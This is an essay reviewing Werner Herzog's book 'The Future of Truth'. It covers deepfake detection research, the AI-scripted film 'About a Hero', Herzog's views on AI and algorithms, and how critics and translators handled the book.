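Experiments give little reason to hope that people will learn to spot fakes by eye or ear. Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid tested voice clones in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025). Listeners thought a clone and a real recording were the same person about 80 per cent of the time, and recognised a cloned voice as artificial only about 60 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Alexander Diel and colleagues pooled 56 papers on deepfakes of all kinds in 2024 and found an average accuracy of about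 56 per cent, which they could not distinguish from chance. Training and other aids raised it to about 65 per cent, which still leaves people wrong about a third of the time. The fakes have also improved since those studies.

But people adapted to older media by checking sources, not by sharpening their senses. Radio listeners could not tell from an announcer's voice whether the news was true, so they learned which stations to trust and compared one report with another. If Herzog means this kind of adaptation, the experiments do not count against him, and it makes sense to judge his advice by whether it helps people check things.

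Herzog's first piece of advice to young directors is to "read, read, read, read, read", as quoted in the Santa Barbara Independent, and he warns that otherwise they will never make anything great. He means this as advice about art, but reading also protects people against false attributions and forged documents. Herzog himself traces Leonardo da Vinci's saying that truth is the daughter of time to the Roman writer Aulus Gellius. Lorenzo Valla needed wide reading to expose the Donation of Constantine as a forgery, but reading doesn't help a parent who gets a phone call in a child's cloned voice.

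"The world reveals itself to those who travel on foot," Herzog writes. Walking helps people check claims about places. Someone who walked behind Potemkin's villages, if they existed, would have learned the truth, and a sceptic could have walked to Niagara. But almost nobody can get into the room where a president is supposed to have given an order. Herzog may care more about the habit of mind, since someone who has seen much of the world firsthand has more to compare with what appears on a screen, but this is hard to test.

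He also tells people to suspect manipulation and revive their critical thinking. Suspicion is the best defence against a fraudster who needs a quick answer, and hanging up and calling back on a known number takes little effort. But suspecting everything does harm. The people who heard the trapper describe Niagara wrongly doubted him. A politician caught on a genuine recording can now call it a deepfake, and a public that distrusts all recordings will be inclined to agree.

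Finally, Herzog wants people to leave their echo chambers, meet others from time to time, and treat the internet "with the same caution as other media. No exceptions." This advice works well for the faked video of the president. If the order were real, newspapers and broadcasters would report it within minutes and governors would respond, so anyone who checks elsewhere before sharing the video will probably find out that it is fake. The advice works less well for material that the news doesn't cover, such as a faked nude picture of a schoolgirl, who suffers even if the people who see it know it is fake.

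Herzog gave a better practical example in an interview with *Der Spiegel* around the end of 2025, translated in Cinema Without Borders' *Der Spiegel’s Interview with Werner Herzog*. He said that on important matters he compares reports from China's news agency, Al Jazeera and the Vatican. When the interviewer objected that the Chinese agency's reports are propaganda, Herzog answered that he was not a fool and could recognise it. Comparing sources with different interests is sound because they are unlikely to share the same lie, but it is unsound to rely on one's own ability to recognise propaganda, since people deceived by good propaganda also trust that ability.

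### *About a Hero*

While Herzog was writing the book, the Polish director Piotr Winiewicz was making a film out of Herzog's words. *About a Hero* opened the documentary festival IDFA in Amsterdam in November 2024. It mixes an invented true-crime story narrated by a synthetic Herzog with real interviews about AI. Winiewicz started from Herzog's boast that a computer would not make a film as good as his in 4,500 years.

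Winiewicz described the method to anlen and Cizek in *The Synthesis*, a column on AI and documentary. From 2018 he and his colleagues built their own writing program, Kaspar, and trained it on Herzog's interviews, voice-overs and books. They generated a passage and used its last sentence as the next prompt, building up characters and places step by step. Then they edited the text heavily into a script, which actors performed.

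The producer, Mads Damsbo, recalled an early test in a podcast interview with Bye, *“About a Hero” Doc Written by AI Trained on Werner Herzog Corpus*. An engineer typed "something", and the program continued with a text that included the line "this is a movie about a hero dreaming up surprisingly ordinary dreams". Damsbo was so fascinated that he searched online for the people it mentioned, until Winiewicz told him to calm down because it was just a computer. Herzog says film audiences complete a film in their own imagination, and Damsbo was doing the same with the program's text, even though nobody had meant anything by it.

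AV Club's *Werner Herzog invites AI "filmmakers" to fail* quotes Herzog telling IndieWire in September 2026 that he had called the idea "phenomenally, abysmally stupid" from the start. He remembered saying "I will not take part in it" and judged the result "a failure, period". Winiewicz gives a warmer account. He told Bye that Herzog gave "his blessings" in reply to the first message, that they met repeatedly over the years, and that the film was "signed off". He told anlen and Cizek that Herzog was an "involuntary actor" in it, "with his permission, of course". JoBlo also reports that Herzog gave permission.

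Most of the conflict disappears if Herzog allowed the film but refused to help with it. In his own account, he said that he respected free speech and that Winiewicz should "go ahead and fail", which is a kind of permission but not an endorsement. It remains unclear whether he recorded anything for the film. When Bye asked whether the recording of Herzog at the beginning was real, Damsbo told Winiewicz not to say, and Winiewicz would only admit that not all of the voice-over was generated. The real passages may come from old interviews, but if Herzog recorded any of them for the film, he did take part a little.

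The two men disagree less about the quality of the script. Winiewicz told Bye that it "is not good" and that the film would not hold up without the interviews. When Herzog saw it in May 2024, he found it closer to James Joyce than to himself, and Winiewicz understood that this was not a compliment. The script's failure is little evidence of what AI can do, because the film-makers began with the tools of 2018 and rewrote much of the text. For example, they reversed a clichéd seduction scene so that a widow now seduces a toaster.

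### From mimicry to handing over thought

Herzog's later remarks about AI films are harsher than those in the book. In 2025 he told the comedian Conan O'Brien that the films he had seen made entirely by AI looked dead. He told *Der Spiegel* that AI's dream sequences were "stillborn" and that people could instantly expose them by their smooth surface and whispering optimism. He also said that AI would not make a film half as good as one of his in the next 2,000 years; his earlier figure was 4,500 years, for a film as good as his. In the same interview he conceded that AI imitates his voice more convincingly than actors do. He responded by recording a video game introduction in which he tried to sound like an AI character.

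Herzog told *Der Spiegel*, in answer to a question about storytelling, that AI can "only imitate". By September 2026 he was making the same charge against people. He told IndieWire that much film-making is so standardised that AI can step in, and that he would welcome it as a replacement for "all the idiots who are into nothing but repeating". By this account, human directors also imitate, and AI does it more cheaply. When *Der Spiegel* asked about film workers who were losing jobs, Herzog told them to stop lamenting and make films that AI could never make. A director with an unusual vision might manage that, but the advice is little help to the sound editors and extras, who do not choose the film.

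That month Herzog received a lifetime award in San Sebastián and told young people to be very careful with AI and not to live "a life dictated by algorithms" (ABC Color, *Herzog pide a los jóvenes evitar "una vida dictada por algoritmos"*, 2026). A few days later, the Berlin newspaper *taz* published *Regisseur Werner Herzog im Interview* (Abeltshauser, 2026), taking its headline from his similar warning that people should make sure they don't hand their thinking over to some algorithm.

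These warnings support the more generous reading of the book that Defector's reviewer offers. On that reading, letting machines think for us is a greater danger than the falsehoods in deepfakes. If truth is a search, people who do this lose first the need to search and then the ability, and with it much of what gives their lives meaning. The reviewer gives the example of people who have AI plan their holidays. Herzog does not argue this at length, but near the end of the book he asks, "Are we really willing to give up thinking, to give up dreaming?"

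The worry that people will stop looking for themselves is stronger than the one about fake presidents, because more accurate AI would not remove it. A chatbot that was always right would tempt people to stop looking even more than one that makes mistakes. But Herzog cannot consistently object to all reliance on someone else's thinking, since in the first chapter he recommends talking to an astrophysicist about space travel and says that the person asking needs no deep knowledge of it. Somebody could put the same questions to a chatbot, check the answers and come away wanting to know more.

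## How reviewers judged the book

The reviewers who liked *The Future of Truth* least still admire Herzog's other work. Felix Haas, who loves the early films, writes in World Literature Today that the book "falls noticeably short" of them. Pressly, in The Nation, ranks Herzog's memoir with his best films but finds the new book "slight and slapdash". Bryan Appleyard, in Engelsberg Ideas, considers Herzog a genius and the book "astounding". According to the publisher's blurb, Bloomberg named it one of the best books of 2025.

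The magazines that advise bookshops and libraries mostly gave verdicts in between. In July 2025, Publishers Weekly's reviewer called the book "scattershot" and "a mixed bag", but expected fans to relish the prose. BookBrowse's *Book Summary and Reviews of The Future of Truth by Werner Herzog* includes two warmer verdicts. Library Journal gave the book a starred review and called it intelligent and thoughtful, and Booklist's reviewer found enough ideas in it for several very thick volumes.

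BookBrowse prints only excerpts of these verdicts, and its excerpt from Kirkus Reviews is a reason to read them with caution. Kirkus's reviewer wrote, "Little is original here, but Herzog is an engaging ally". The excerpt omits the first five words, so what remains is accurate but misrepresents the reviewer's opinion. Herzog could cite this as an example of facts that do not add up to the truth, though correcting it requires restoring the missing words rather than inventing anything.

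### Whether the book has a thesis

Haas found a hundred pages of loosely connected anecdotes that "do not build any kind of central thesis". For example, Herzog asks early on whether we already live in a post-truth age, but Haas found little except a list of fakes in the ninth chapter, which has "post-truth" in its title. Near the end, Herzog mentions that neuroscientists basically agree that the brain makes a model of reality rather than a picture of it, and then drops the subject. That remark deserved more space, because if everybody lives with a model, a book about truth ought to discuss what makes one model better than another, and facts would surely come into it.

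Appleyard readily names the book's main theme, that facts do not and cannot constitute truth. Haas, trying to name a guiding idea, arrives at almost the same one, the distinction between accountant's truth and ecstatic truth. The two reviewers largely agree about what is in the book but disagree about whether it is enough. Haas has the better case, because a reader could accept the theme Appleyard names and still not know what Herzog thinks truth is.

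Herzog comes closest to defining ecstatic truth in a passage that The New Republic quotes, where he says that imagination and invention lead to a deeper layer of truth and "a distant echo of something that can illuminate us". He does not say what that "something" is.

In interviews, Herzog has defended not defining truth. He told Zenou that people know vaguely in which direction truth lies, and that the rest is "nothing but search". He told Lichtenberg about a survey in which 2,000 philosophers had tried to define truth and "nobody has a real answer". He may have meant David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 survey, which about 1,800 philosophers answered. About half of them favoured the correspondence theory, which holds that a statement is true if it matches the facts. About a quarter preferred a deflationary theory, which holds that calling a statement true adds little to the statement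 itself. So most philosophers do have an answer, though they disagree on it. The most popular answer is close to the dictionary's "conformity with fact", which Herzog called the "definition of a complete dimwit" in his interview with Zenou.

Haas complained that Herzog never defines *ecstatic* truth, but did not ask him to settle what truth is. People can look for something before they can define it, as doctors look for the cause of a new disease. Still, the disagreements of philosophers don't excuse Herzog for leaving his own term vague.

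Pressly suspects that Herzog may not want to understand the term, for fear of having nothing left to look for. Herzog has come close to admitting this. Talking to Lichtenberg about *Ghost Elephants*, his documentary about a kind of giant elephant that may not exist, he said that it is sometimes better to keep a dream than to see it fulfilled. In a Los Angeles conversation in November 2023, described in the Goethe-Institut's *Werner Herzog in Conversation*, he said of truth, "I know I will never find it". This attitude has served him well as a film-maker but is poorly suited to explaining an idea.

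Reviewers disagree about how worried Herzog is. Appleyard thinks he becomes "prophetic, even messianic" towards the end, when he warns that people don't have much time to grow up. The New Republic's reviewer noticed the same warning, but thinks Herzog has accepted the fakes and cannot bring himself to dread them. The book supports both readings, since Herzog foresees manipulation on a vast scale but also expects people to adapt. He never says how much damage he expects before they adapt.

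Defector's reviewer does find an argument in the book, by reading it as a story about two animals. One is the pig of Palermo, which grew into the shape of its prison. The other is a penguin in Herzog's Antarctic documentary *Encounters at the End of the World* (2007), which left its colony and set off alone for the mountains, where it would almost certainly die. On this reading, technology is making people like the pig, and Herzog wants them to be more like the penguin. The interpretation is attractive and connects chapters that otherwise have little in common. But although the penguin is on the front cover, Herzog never explains it in the text, so the reviewer had to supply much of the argument. Herzog would probably be delighted, since he wants viewers to imagine a second film, but Haas could still reply that readers should not have to write the book's argument themselves.

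### How much of it is new

Pressly makes the best-documented complaint, which is that Herzog repeats himself. Besides the pig, which had already appeared in Herzog's diaries, he found whole chapters of anecdotes from the memoir, *Every Man for Himself and God Against All*, and remarks about truth that repeat earlier works almost word for word. Much of this material is also in *A Guide for the Perplexed*, a book of interviews with Paul Cronin, and Herzog had explained his false Pascal quotation even earlier, in the Milan speech. Other reviewers noticed the repetition too. Publishers Weekly called the defence of poetic licence "familiar", and The New Republic pointed out the overlap with the memoir.

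Pressly goes further and says the book feels as if Herzog wrote it to fulfil a contract or pay for a film. He offers no evidence for this, and the dates suggest a more ordinary reason why the book shares stories with Herzog's memoir. The memoir came out in German in August 2022, and Herzog signed the foreword to *The Future of Truth* only eleven months later. The English translations appeared almost two years apart, so English readers could reasonably have expected more new thinking than Herzog had had time to do.

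Readers new to Herzog will not notice the repetition, and reviewers who know his earlier work differ on how much it matters. George Yatchisin, in the California Review of Books, knows that work well and approvingly describes the book as a summation of Herzog's life project. Appleyard remarks that Herzog has used the line about travelling on foot before, "and here he says it again", but doesn't seem to mind. Pressly thinks such lines have begun to sound like "inert slogans", though he considers one story good enough to tell twice. In it, Herzog meets the boxer Mike Tyson, who turns out to know a great deal about the Merovingians, a dynasty of early medieval Frankish kings.

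Pressly's more serious criticism is that the old stories offer no new insight into fake news or the future of truth. He found little in the AI chapter either. A summation of fifty years of film-making can be worth reading, but most of those years came before anyone could make a convincing deepfake, so Herzog needed to explain how his older ideas apply to the new fakes.

Herzog spoke to Zenou and Lichtenberg before Pressly's review came out and did not discuss the reuse with either of them. According to the notes for an episode of The Freakonomics Radio Book Club, he is not afraid of bad reviews.

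Pressly advises readers who want to understand ecstatic truth to read the memoir instead. He quotes a passage in which Herzog, aged sixteen, is out at night with fishermen off Crete, with stars above him and lamplit fish flashing below, and feels certain that he will die before he is eighteen. The passage conveys what Herzog means by ecstasy better than any explanation in the later book. It also shows that such certainty can be wrong, since Herzog is now in his eighties. Criterion's *Werner Herzog’s Own Ecstatic Truth* recounts that Dwight Garner enjoyed the memoir but opened his New York Times review of it with "I don't believe a word".

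### Whether the loose form suits the subject

Defector's reviewer enjoyed the book, calling it "cheerfully unsystematic", with chapters that drift from one concern to the next like blog posts. The New Republic's reviewer called it a "hyperlinked hodgepodge". Herzog moves from the false Neros to the death of Princess Diana, and then to Enron, an energy company that built a fake trading floor with phones and computers to look busier than it was. Yatchisin defends the digressions, arguing that Herzog wanders in thought as much as he does on foot.

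There is a good argument for writing this way, since a neat conclusion would contradict the idea that truth is a search that never ends. Appleyard says that none of Herzog's works quite resolves into a simple idea, and he thinks this book explains why. But an endless search can still make progress by ruling out wrong answers, which Herzog seldom does.

Pressly would have accepted a loose form, such as a collage or a set of aphorisms, but he thinks Herzog only stitched old passages together. In a good collage, each piece changes how people see the piece beside it. Herzog manages this at the start, where the legend of the mirror makes the trapper's certainty seem less justified. He manages it less well in the history of fakes, where a reader could skip Numa or Potemkin without missing anything later. Haas doubts that this chapter adds much to the familiar point that rulers lie and people lie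 to them.

Herzog also spends several pages on the plot of *La forza del destino*. Appleyard counts nearly four, and Defector's reviewer counts five in a chapter of seven, though they may have used different editions. Whether that is too long is a matter of taste. Herzog has a reason for the length, because the sillier the plot looks, the more remarkable it is that audiences believe in its emotions. But as Appleyard notes, the music makes them believe. The book has no music, so readers who don't know the opera get four or five pages of absurd plot and have to take it on trust that the emotions are convincing.

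Some of the disappointment probably comes from how the publishers described the book. Carl Hanser's description, printed with the sample of the German edition, promises a string of reflections and memories for anyone capable of wonder. The American description, which BookBrowse reproduces, says Herzog tries to answer one of humanity's deepest questions and looks for a remedy for fake news. Anyone who bought the book for that remedy would have reason to complain, since by Haas's count Herzog gives a page and a half to reading and walking, a page to caution and two sentences to education. Ben Sixsmith, in the Washington Examiner, values this advice more highly, because he thinks judging what facts mean takes wisdom as well as technique. He also calls the book "short and digressive", but says it challenges its readers, which he does not expect from beloved cultural icons.

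### The German edition and the translation

The Battleground reviewed the German edition in English in May 2024. Its reviewer pointed out that Herzog had often made the same case before. The reviewer doubted that his distinction between storytelling and deception would survive close analysis, but was persuaded by the conviction with which he draws it. This is a weak defence, since swindlers also speak with conviction. The reviewer also suggested that Herzog may be less a film director than a writer who prefers cinema to the page. Reviews by German critics are hard to find, and one review in English is not enough to tell whether they judged the book differently.

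Reviewers of the English edition agree about the translation more than about anything else. Yatchisin calls it graceful, Booklist's reviewer nimble, and Zenou beautiful. None of them compares it with the German, from which Michael Hofmann sometimes departs quite freely. Herzog writes that his imitated conversation with the Slovenian philosopher is "ohne Sinn" (without sense), which Hofmann translates as "meaningless twaddle". Hofmann's phrase is funnier and has become one of the most quoted in the book. In the German first chapter, the search for truth gives people meaning and dignity ("Sinn und Würde") and distinguishes them from the cows in the pasture. Hofmann changes this to "meaning and purpose" and the cows to "beasts in the fields". "Purpose" is a little weaker than "dignity", because Herzog thinks the search is worth making even if it achieves nothing. But the idea is not lost, since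 "dignity" appears in a later line that Appleyard quotes.
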